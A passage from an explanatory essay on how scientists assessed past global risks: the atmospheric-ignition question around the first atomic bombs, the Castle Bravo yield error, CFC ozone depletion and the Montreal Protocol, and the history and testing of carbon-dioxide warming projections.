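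Los Alamos forwarded the letter to the head of the bomb project on March 13. Two days later, Bethe published a general answer to such fears, comparing the bomb with the stars. Water or air around a bomb would be about 20 times cooler than the center of a typical star, where fusion is so slow that the sun would need millions of years to use up its carbon. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, whereas heat from a bomb would leave a small volume of water almost at once. Bethe calculated that even at the temperature of a star's center, water would lose at least 10²⁶ times as much energy as it gained.

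This margin is vastly larger than 1.6 because Bethe used temperatures that bombs or stars reach, while LA-602 covered temperatures far beyond either. His margin therefore depended on knowing how hot a bomb could make its surroundings. He recognized this and wrote that anyone planning to test an improved bomb would have to do a new study first.

Bethe also denied that he was extrapolating far. Experimenters had already studied nuclear collisions at higher energies than those around a bomb, and the theory for extending their results to lower energies had held up in every test. This answers Bridgman's objection about the known reactions, because the explosion would be larger than any experiment but its individual collisions would be less energetic. It is a weaker answer to his worry about effects that nobody had thought of. Stars offer a little reassurance about those, because they contain the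 same elements at higher temperatures, but Bethe treated them only as supporting evidence because astronomers had inferred those temperatures from theory.

### Three in a million or impossible

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculations put the chance slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller and seems to be a mistake.

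In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

Bethe is more convincing about the physics. LA-602 compares energy losses with energy gains and contains no probability. If the losses are larger for every possible value of the inputs, the calculation leaves no chance of ignition, not even three in a million. A probability would make sense only as a measure of doubt about the calculation itself, which could contain a mistake.

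Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, which is a weaker claim than "impossible". Bethe himself conceded in 1946 that some scientists might see a remote chance that the theory was wrong somewhere. Such doubts matter when an error could kill everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths, even without counting future generations.

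### Later checks

After President Truman announced the hydrogen bomb program in 1950, physicists at Oak Ridge set out to measure the fusion cross section of nitrogen, which LA-602 had lacked. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where the work took place, Alexander Zucker spent about nine months building a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles, to produce beams of nitrogen nuclei. He and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section and found it too small for ignition to be a credible threat. Y-12 says that Zucker's task was to settle the ignition question, but Wiescher and Langanke report that nobody told the experimenters directly what the data were for.

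The experiment partly tested the most important unknown and showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Kolata and DeYoung (1982) later supported this result in *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14*, finding that the fusion cross section levels off at a lower value than earlier patterns had suggested.

The physicist Gregory Breit made new calculations for the hydrogen bomb and, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, found a runaway reaction unlikely. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, 2,500 times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, without igniting the atmosphere.

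Dudley's article led the US government to ask for another check. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air. His team set the nitrogen cross section for fast collisions at five times the geometric value, which was more than enough to eliminate LA-602's margin of 1.6 at the highest temperatures. The reaction still died out, after producing less than 2.5% as much energy as the explosion, because the surrounding air cooled too quickly. In a second simulation, a 500-megaton explosion did not ignite a sea with more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium.

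Batzel's colleagues Weaver and Wood (1979) concluded in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* that no explosion could set off a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the earth's atmosphere or oceans. Igniting an ocean would take both about 20 times as much deuterium as the real one contains and an explosion of 20 million megatons, which is 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet bomb.

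### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, 2.1 to 2.5 times the prediction.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. That explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel, as inert, when fast neutrons can turn it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers did know little about this reaction, and the Los Alamos estimate of its cross section rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern Los Alamos simulations show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick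 suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in how the designers modeled materials under extreme pressure, and say the real cause may never be fully understood.

Whatever the source of the error, the prediction of Bravo's yield failed because it was a best estimate. To get the yield right, the designers needed every important input to be nearly correct, or the errors to cancel out. Konopinski and colleagues only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains. If they had used best estimates, an error as large as Bravo's in the dangerous direction would have more than erased a safety factor of 1.6. Their conclusion held because they had chosen inputs from the dangerous end of the plausible range, so better measurements increased the safety factor.

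According to *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history of the test, the scientists running Bravo also asked the designers for the largest yield they should allow for, and on February 18 they received an answer of about 15 megatons. Their policy was to use the maximum yield when protecting people and the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

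The team also considered a worst case for fallout, but only for the lower part of the cloud. The forecasters expected almost no wind between 5,000 and 15,000 feet, so to be careful they assumed a 10-knot wind blowing toward the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik. At that speed, fallout would have taken 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap, and they concluded that none should arrive. They were right about the low winds, but most of the radioactive material had risen into the stratosphere, and it fell on both atolls from there. Fallout would have reached the islanders even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud almost as large.

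## Ozone depletion by chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In the 1930s, chemists at General Motors introduced them as refrigerants to replace poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs are neither, and they react with almost nothing, so companies also put them in spray cans and foam. According to *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020), companies produced more than 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in 1974.

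In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed toward Antarctica with a detector he had invented, which could find one part of a gas in a trillion parts of air. He found CFC-11 in every sample. He wanted to use it to trace how air moves between the hemispheres, and nobody suspected it was dangerous. But the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as companies had ever made, so almost nothing was removing it. F. Sherwood Rowland, then a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, recalls in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) asking what would eventually become of the molecules. Mario Molina joined him in 1973 to work on the question, though neither had much experience with the atmosphere.

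### Where the molecules go

Most gases released at ground level soon disappear. Visible sunlight breaks up colored gases such as chlorine, and rain washes out gases that dissolve easily. Hydroxyl, a reactive molecule made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, attacks almost anything with a bond between carbon and hydrogen. CFCs are colorless, dissolve poorly and have no such bonds, so these processes don't remove them.

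CFCs therefore drift until some reach the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometers up that contains most of the world's ozone. Ozone molecules have three oxygen atoms and absorb ultraviolet light that would harm living things, which also shields the CFCs below them. At 25 to 30 kilometers, above most of the ozone, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split chlorine atoms off CFCs. Few CFC molecules are that high at any moment, so CFCs break down slowly. Molina and Rowland calculated that the average molecule would last 40 to 75 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12.

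The freed chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from the ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). That atom then joins a free oxygen atom (O), which might otherwise have formed new ozone. The chlorine is left unchanged and can repeat the process.

At an altitude of 30 kilometers, a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, so it destroys about 1,000 ozone molecules before it reacts with methane. That reaction puts the chlorine into hydrogen chloride, which doesn't attack ozone, but hydroxyl can later free it to destroy ozone again. Rowland estimated that one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in all, which would take about 100 such rounds. At that rate, a gram of chlorine would destroy about 135 kilograms of ozone.

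Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the predicted net loss was much smaller. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Molina and Rowland expected ozone to decline by 7 to 13% over the next century. Each 1% loss lets through about 2% more ultraviolet light. The National Academy of Sciences predicted that this would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

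### What supported the prediction

Schummer says the work took only four months because other scientists had already published all the data. Laboratories had measured how quickly chlorine reacts with the main gases in the stratosphere and which wavelengths CFC-11 absorbs. Lovelock had measured how much CFC-11 was in the air.

Chemists also knew of a similar cycle. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had shown that nitric oxide (NO) could destroy ozone in the same way:

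NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already found the chlorine cycle earlier in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. According to Rowland (1987), their work was still unpublished when he and Molina found the cycle independently. Molina and Rowland's new contribution was to identify chlorofluorocarbons as a much larger source of chlorine.

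At the time of the prediction, nobody had detected a chlorine compound in the stratosphere. In 1975 two groups used balloons to collect air there and found that the amount of CFC-11 fell with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated. This confirmed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and that ultraviolet light broke them up.

CFCs might still have been disappearing through some unknown process lower in the atmosphere. Scientists could check for every such process at once by comparing the amount of CFCs released with the amount still in the air. By 1995 the best estimates of the average lifetimes were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, both within the ranges originally estimated.

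A burst of solar protons in August 1972 provided a test of the nitrogen cycle by producing nitric oxide in the upper atmosphere near the poles. A satellite recorded an almost immediate fall in ozone that lasted several weeks. Cicerone reports in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* that later calculations matched this fall very well up to 50 kilometers. By 1980 James Anderson's group had also measured chlorine atoms and ClO in the stratosphere, but total ozone fluctuates so much that nobody could yet measure the predicted loss.

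### A duty to look for hazards

Companies had been making CFCs for about 40 years before anyone did this calculation. Schummer thinks chemists felt safe because they knew the structure of these simple molecules and assumed they therefore knew everything important about them. But a molecule's effect on the ozone layer can't be predicted from its structure alone.

Schummer argues that scientists have a moral duty to look for hazards and warn of them. He reasons that people have a duty to rescue someone who is drowning if they can recognize the danger and help without unreasonable sacrifice, and that scientists have a special duty because they can recognize dangers that others can't. He adds that setting up a government office to assess new technology doesn't relieve scientists of this duty, just as employing a lifeguard doesn't excuse a bystander who watches someone drown while the lifeguard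 is away.

The rescue analogy supports a duty to warn better than a duty to search for dangers, because a chemist choosing a research topic, unlike a bystander who sees a person in a lake, doesn't know whether anyone is in danger. Schummer concedes that nobody could test every combination of chemicals. He limits the duty to search to what a scientist is able to do and, at first, to cases where someone suspects serious harm. He also says that people deserve praise only for doing more than morality expects, which is hard to reconcile with praising Molina and Rowland for doing their duty.

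Molina and Rowland already knew of the danger by early 1974, so their duty to warn is easier to defend. Schummer thinks a scientist in that position must do more than publish a paper. Molina and Rowland's article in *Nature* attracted almost no attention, but a press conference that September led to national coverage.

### Industry's objections

CFC makers and users set up a Committee on Atmospheric Science, which disputed every step of the argument that CFCs deplete ozone and blamed volcanoes for ozone loss. Schummer considers most of the committee's arguments very poor. Even if volcanoes added chlorine, that wouldn't make the chlorine from CFCs harmless, and Cicerone found no measurable effect of volcanoes in the ozone record up to 1981.

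DuPont, the largest American producer, promised to stop making CFCs if someone produced credible evidence of harm. Schummer thinks the company wanted to buy time by arguing over what counted as credible. The manufacturers' belief that CFCs were safe in the stratosphere was also an untested hypothesis, since it was based on how CFCs behaved near the ground. By 1976 the warning had better support, because the balloon measurements had confirmed part of it.

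The New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* notes that in September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone but advised postponing regulation. A month later, US agencies proposed phasing out CFCs in spray cans, and a ban on nonessential uses took effect in December 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays. Spray cans were easier to regulate first because substitutes existed and many Americans had already stopped buying those with CFCs.

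### Estimates that kept changing

The Academy's National Research Council repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued. Its estimates were 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, according to Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980). A British government report expressed doubt that anyone understood ozone well enough for such figures to mean much. Cicerone estimated a loss of perhaps 6% in a background paper for the Council's 1982 report, and in 1984 the Council's estimate fell to 2 to 4%. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues reported in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (1985) that newer calculations gave 5 to 9%.

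Estimates for supersonic aircraft changed just as much. These planes would fly in the stratosphere, and in 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitric oxide from their engines could destroy ozone there. A group at the Livermore laboratory recalculated the eventual effect of a large fleet and of steady CFC emissions almost every year. Johnston and colleagues give these results for total ozone:

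| Year of calculation | CFCs | Supersonic fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | – | −10% |
| 1975 | −14% | – |
| 1977 | −7% | – |
| 1978 | – | +4% |
| 1979 | −19% | – |
| 1981 | −5% | −7% |
| 1984 | −4% | −12% |
| 1985 | −7% | −11% |

In the best calculation available in 1978, the planes increased ozone. The result had changed because chemists had measured reaction rates more accurately and added reactions they had previously overlooked. The assumed fleet size and amount of CFCs were the same as before.

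Most of the changes after 1977 involved hydroxyl. It increases the damage from CFCs by releasing chlorine from hydrogen chloride, but reduces the damage from aircraft by turning nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) into nitric acid, which doesn't attack ozone. Between 1979 and 1981, laboratory measurements showed that four reactions that use up hydroxyl were faster than scientists had thought. This lowered the calculated amount of hydroxyl, so the estimate of damage from CFCs fell and the estimate for aircraft rose.

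The forecasts also depended on other gases. Johnston and colleagues found that some models predicted almost no change in total ozone if methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide increased along with CFCs. Reason used the changing estimates to criticize the ozone warnings, pointing out that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase.

But the estimates for a height of 40 kilometers, where the original chlorine cycle works best, were much more stable. The 1985 models that held temperature fixed all predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 62 to 64% of the ozone there. Rowland says the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) had concluded that a loss at about that height had already begun. The disagreement was mainly about the stratosphere below 30 kilometers, where most of the ozone is and winds matter as much as chemistry.

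To estimate the uncertainty, two scientists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran their model hundreds of times with different plausible reaction rates. At 1985 emissions, the average predicted ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so results within one standard deviation ranged from under 1% to about 12%. Johnston and colleagues warned that such calculations could not account for reactions nobody had thought of.

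### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone about 3 millimeters thick at ground level. By 1984 it was below 200. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but according to Schummer the people working with its data seem to have mistaken them for errors.

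No model had predicted the large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Molina told the Academy of Achievement that he and Rowland had made only a general prediction and that the loss surprised them. In one of the more detailed models in the 1985 assessment, ozone near the South Pole fell by about 2% for each part per billion of added chlorine. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had added about one part per billion by 1980, so the model implied a loss of a few percent, but ozone over Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third.

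The original cycle couldn't explain such a loss, because the lower stratosphere near the pole has very few of the free oxygen atoms that the second reaction needs. The reactions that explain it begin in winter, when strong winds trap a mass of air over Antarctica in darkness. The air cools to about −80°C, and clouds of ice and nitric acid form. Most of the chlorine in this air is in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't attack ozone. These two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles to form chlorine gas.

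When the sun returns, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms that attack ozone and form ClO. Normally nitrogen dioxide would turn much of the ClO back into chlorine nitrate, but the clouds have locked up most of the nitrogen in nitric acid. ClO therefore builds up until its molecules start reacting with each other:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

The freed chlorine atoms can then attack more ozone without needing free oxygen atoms. The reaction requires two ClO molecules to meet, so doubling the ClO concentration makes it about four times as fast. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had said they were leaving out reactions on particles because too little was known about them, so they had identified the gap in their theory without knowing how important it was.

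Other scientists suggested that a change in winds or in natural chemistry had caused the hole. Some pointed out that the spring stratosphere had become colder, but the cooling came after the ozone loss, which had left less ozone to absorb sunlight and warm the air. In 1986 an expedition led by the American chemist Susan Solomon found high levels of ClO at the heights where ozone was disappearing.

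Flights from Punta Arenas, Chile, in 1987 provided stronger evidence. On August 23, a few days after sunlight returned, a high-altitude plane found abundant ClO in the trapped air but little change in ozone. By September 16, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone, and ozone was low wherever ClO was high along the plane's path. A change in winds could have lowered the ozone but wouldn't have filled the same air with ClO.

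### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on the same day as the September flight and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They had signed a weaker agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before Farman published his results. Theory alone had been enough to prompt research and some national bans, but governments agreed to worldwide cuts only after the hole had been observed. Schummer nevertheless regards the protocol as an example of precaution, because nobody had yet confirmed a global loss of ozone.

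Confirmation of ozone loss in the north came in 1988. Analyses of northern ozone records had shown no significant loss as late as 1985, but they had combined all months. Rowland and Neil Harris compared each month separately in a Swiss record going back to 1931, and found less ozone after 1970 in several autumn and winter months. An international panel then found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. CFC producers quickly changed their attitude, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. Two years later they moved the date for the main industrial countries to 1996.

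The Goddard model gives a rough estimate of the ozone loss the world avoided. Emissions 3.5 times as high as in 1985 would eventually have destroyed about 31% of all ozone, give or take 17 percentage points. Emissions growing by 3% a year would have reached that level around 2027. The model left out reactions on polar clouds, so it probably underestimated the loss over Antarctica.

The hole still forms every year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the US atmospheric agency (NOAA 2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. Unusual weather explains the 2026 hole's size, so the two years are weak evidence about the long-term trend. NOAA quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.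 The protocol's full effect was larger than that, because without it the levels of these chemicals would have kept rising.

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Those dates depend on compliance with the protocol and on what it covers. Schummer cites measurements of new CFC-11 emissions from eastern Asia after 2012, which would violate the protocol. The protocol also still lets factories use ozone-destroying chemicals to make other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this use are slowing the recovery.

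The newest assessment by the WMO and the UN Environment Programme, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has so far appeared as an executive summary, with the full report due at the end of 2026. It also covers proposals to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere. Such particles could affect ozone by providing surfaces for chlorine reactions, as particles from Pinatubo did after its 1991 eruption.

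## Warming from carbon dioxide

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide (CO₂) to the air, where it absorbs infrared radiation, which carries heat away from the earth. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO₂ in the air would warm the planet by several degrees. He had the mechanism right but did not regard the warming as a danger. By 1965, a panel advising the US president regarded it as one.

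### How CO₂ warms the surface

Sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light, which passes through clear air with little loss. The ground warms and gives off infrared radiation. Water vapor and CO₂ absorb much of this radiation and give off infrared radiation themselves, some of it back toward the ground.

The earth must radiate as much energy as it absorbs from the sun. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, and his colleagues calculated in 1981 that this requires an average temperature of −18°C, but the surface averages 15°C. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometer of altitude, so the radiation that escapes to space comes from an average height of about 5 kilometers.

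Extra CO₂ makes it harder for infrared radiation to get through the upper air, so the radiation escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The earth then absorbs more energy than it loses, and the surface and lower atmosphere warm until the energy lost again equals the energy absorbed. Raising the average escape height by 150 meters would warm the surface by about 1°C.

CO₂ absorbs most strongly at a wavelength of about 15 micrometers. The air is already opaque there, so more gas makes little difference. But as the physicist Gilbert Plass explained in American Scientist's *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate*, more CO₂ also makes the air opaque at other wavelengths. Absorption falls off roughly exponentially on either side of the peak, so each doubling of CO₂ widens the opaque band by about the same amount and adds about the same warming. Warming therefore grows with the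 logarithm of the concentration:

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the old concentration, C is the new one, and S is the *sensitivity*, the warming per doubling.

Suppose S is 3°C. The air held about 290 parts per million (ppm) of CO₂ in the mid-nineteenth century and holds about 425 ppm now. That increase would eventually warm the earth by 3 × log₂(425/290), or about 1.65°C. Another 135 ppm would add only about 1.2°C. The formula gives the warming after the oceans have finished warming in response, which takes decades or longer, and it leaves out other gases and pollution.

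### Arrhenius and Callendar

In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, Arrhenius used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the moon. He assumed that relative humidity would stay the same as the air warmed, so warmer air would contain more water vapor, which would add to the warming. According to *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008), he estimated 5 to 6°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, about twice the usual estimate today.

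Arrhenius expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to take 3,000 years to double according to Peterson and colleagues, or 1,000 according to *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011). He also thought a little warming would be fine. Better physics alone would not have changed his mind, because the danger depended on how fast people would burn fuel and how the warming would affect them.

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer and amateur meteorologist, argued that the warming had already begun. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (Callendar 1938), he calculated from the absorption of CO₂ and water vapor that the earth should be warming by 0.003°C a year. Records from 200 weather stations showed warming of 0.005°C a year over the previous half century. He also found that measured CO₂ had increased between about 1900 and 1935, and air trapped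 in ice later confirmed the increase.

The temperature records seemed to support Callendar's theory, but Archer and Pierrehumbert say that human influence did not rise above natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar had left out the extra water vapor that Arrhenius included. He assumed that three-quarters of emitted CO₂ stayed in the air, when the true share is about half. He also assumed that emissions would stay constant, but they grew exponentially. Like Arrhenius, he welcomed the warming. Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world* (2013) recounts his hope that it would hold back the "deadly glaciers".

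In 1957 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring CO₂ in Hawaii and Antarctica, far from local pollution. By 1965 his data showed that CO₂ levels were rising much faster than Arrhenius had expected. That year, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned that CO₂ could change the climate in ways no country could control on its own.

### A column of air

Scientists still disagreed about how large the warming would be. Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* that in 1963 the physicist Fritz Möller got very different answers when he changed his assumptions slightly. Möller called the theory "very questionable". He had considered only the balance of radiation at the surface, but the surface also loses heat to rising air, and that loss changes when the air above it warms.

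In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald solved this problem by calculating the balance for a whole column of air. They used measurements of how gases absorb radiation and of how humidity varies with height. In their model, rising air carried heat upward whenever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometer. They assumed that cloud cover and relative humidity stayed the same.

*Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2021) shows that, in a climate model, doubling CO₂ from 300 to 600 ppm warmed the surface by 2.36°C and halving it to 150 ppm cooled the surface by 2.28°C. The two changes are nearly equal, as expected if temperature varies with the logarithm of CO₂ concentration. When the amount of water vapor was held fixed, the warming from doubling was only a little more than half as large.

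In the model, extra CO₂ also cooled the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed the whole atmosphere. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences regards this difference as confirmation that CO₂ is responsible for the warming. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, so the observed cooling can't be attributed to CO₂ alone, but it is evidence against the sun as the cause of the warming.

### The cooling forecast of 1971

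Average temperatures had meanwhile been falling since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere. Some scientists blamed *aerosols*, fine particles such as smoke and dust that can reflect sunlight. In *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* (1971), the NASA scientists Rasool and Schneider calculated that quadrupling the amount of aerosol could cool the earth by up to 3.5°C, which they thought could start an ice age if it lasted several years. They calculated that doubling CO₂ would warm the earth by only 0.8°C.

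Rasool and Schneider modeled the aerosols as a layer in the lowest kilometer of the atmosphere. The particles blocked visible light about nine times as strongly as infrared radiation, so they kept out more heat than they trapped. The two scientists thought a fourfold increase in aerosols was possible because of a projection that people's capacity to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in 50 years.

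Stephen Schneider later acknowledged that he had overestimated the amount of aerosol and underestimated the greenhouse effect, according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to Global Cooling?* Both errors made cooling look more likely. The 1971 paper had already noted that it found less than a third as much warming from CO₂ as Manabe and Wetherald had. It attributed the difference partly to lower values for how strongly CO₂ absorbs radiation and partly to how the model handled wavelengths that water vapor also absorbs.

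When critics objected, Rasool and Schneider agreed in *Aerosol concentrations* (1972) that their conclusions depended critically on their assumptions, such as placing most of the particles below the clouds. By 1975 Schneider and a colleague had corrected the model after checking it against the effects of volcanic dust. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Aerosols* (2026), the new version predicted that warming from CO₂ would dominate soon after 1980. Hansen's group tested its own model on the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali and got both the size and the timing of the cooling right.

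Rasool and Schneider were right that aerosols can cool the earth. Industrial haze and volcanoes caused the mid-century cooling in the Northern Hemisphere, and haze has continued to offset part of the greenhouse warming. But rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while CO₂ remains for centuries. The amount of aerosol in the air therefore keeps rising only if emissions keep rising, and industrial countries were already passing clean-air laws.

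Peterson and colleagues searched the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 7 to cooling and 20 to neither. Not all of these papers made forecasts, because one that only estimated the effect of doubling CO₂ counted as pointing to warming. But the same rule applied to papers on cooling by aerosols, so the count is good evidence against the claim, often made by critics of climate science, that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. Magazines such as *Newsweek* gave cooling more prominence.

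In 1975, when the temperature record gave little reason to worry about warming, the geochemist Wallace Broecker predicted that the cooling then under way would give way to pronounced warming within about a decade (Broecker (1975), in *Climatic change*). The warming came, although he had attributed the cooling to a natural cycle and not to aerosols.

### The Charney report

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to judge the evidence. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling CO₂ would warm the earth by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They explained the main effects with a simple formula:

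warming = ΔQ/λ

Here ΔQ is the extra heating and λ is the extra energy the earth loses for each degree of warming.

- Doubling CO₂ adds about 4 watts per square meter. Researchers had tested the methods behind this figure against laboratory measurements.
- If only the temperature changes, λ is also about 4, so the earth warms by 1°C.
- Extra water vapor cuts λ to about 2, which doubles the warming to 2°C.
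- Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. This lowers λ to about 1.7 and raises the warming to 2.4°C.

The panel based its final estimate mainly on five computer simulations by Manabe's and Hansen's groups, which gave warming of about 2 to 3.9°C. It took 2°C and 3.5°C as rough bounds, then lowered the bottom by 0.5°C and raised the top by 1°C, for a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

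Clouds were one of the weakest parts of the models. The panel calculated that 1% more cloud at every level would reduce the heating by 0.4 watts per square meter. At that rate, 10% more cloud would cancel the direct effect of doubling CO₂. Nobody had detailed enough observations to check how the models handled clouds, but the panel looked for an effect that could make the warming negligible and found none.

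The simulations also left out the deep ocean, which the panel thought could delay the warming by decades. People might therefore get no clear warning until a large change was inevitable. The report's foreword cautioned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

### Testing the old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, a 2020 paper by Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues, compared old projections with the temperatures measured after their publication. This is a stricter test than matching past temperatures, because nobody could have adjusted a model to fit measurements that did not yet exist. The main analysis covered 17 projections. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Each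 comparison ran to 2017 or to the end of the projection, whichever came first.

A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

Some projections might have failed because their authors guessed wrong about future emissions. The team therefore also compared the warming with the change in *forcing*, the heating or cooling influence of greenhouse gases and pollution:

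implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing)

The figure 3.7 is the forcing from doubled CO₂, in watts per square meter. With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections passed. Five that had failed now passed, and one from 1970 that had passed now failed. Rasool and Schneider's projection failed both tests because it showed too little warming.

The correction made a large difference to Hansen's 1988 projections. His middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%, but it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Allowing for that leaves an error of roughly 20%, which is within the uncertainty of the test.

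The correction did not make the projections more accurate on average. Hausfather and colleagues gave each one a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, and the average was 0.69 both before and after. Several models from the 1970s had matched the temperature record partly because two omissions happened to offset each other. They left out the time oceans take to warm, which made the warming too fast, and other greenhouse gases, which made the forcing too small. The 17 projections were also not fully independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 paper.

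Correcting for forcing is fair when testing the physics, because climate models don't predict how much coal people will burn or what laws they will pass. It is less fair when judging forecasts, because someone designing a sea wall needs to know how warm the world will actually become, and a wrong guess about emissions can do as much harm as a mistake in the physics. Hansen's middle scenario overestimated methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the CFCs governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Charney and colleagues' estimate of when CO₂ would double also depended heavily on assumed fuel use. They expected doubling by about 2030 if fuel use grew by 4% a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if it stayed constant.

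### Observed and projected warming in 2026

Forster and colleagues (2026) estimate that 2016 to 2025 was 1.26°C warmer than 1850 to 1900, and that people caused 1.24°C of this, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. The simple formula gave 1.65°C for CO₂ alone at a sensitivity of 3°C. The two estimates need not match, because the oceans are still warming in response and aerosols offset some warming, while other greenhouse gases add to it. CO₂ rose by 15.6 ppm between 2019 and 2025, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026), or about 2.6 ppm a year, compared with about 1 ppm a year between 1958 and 1979.

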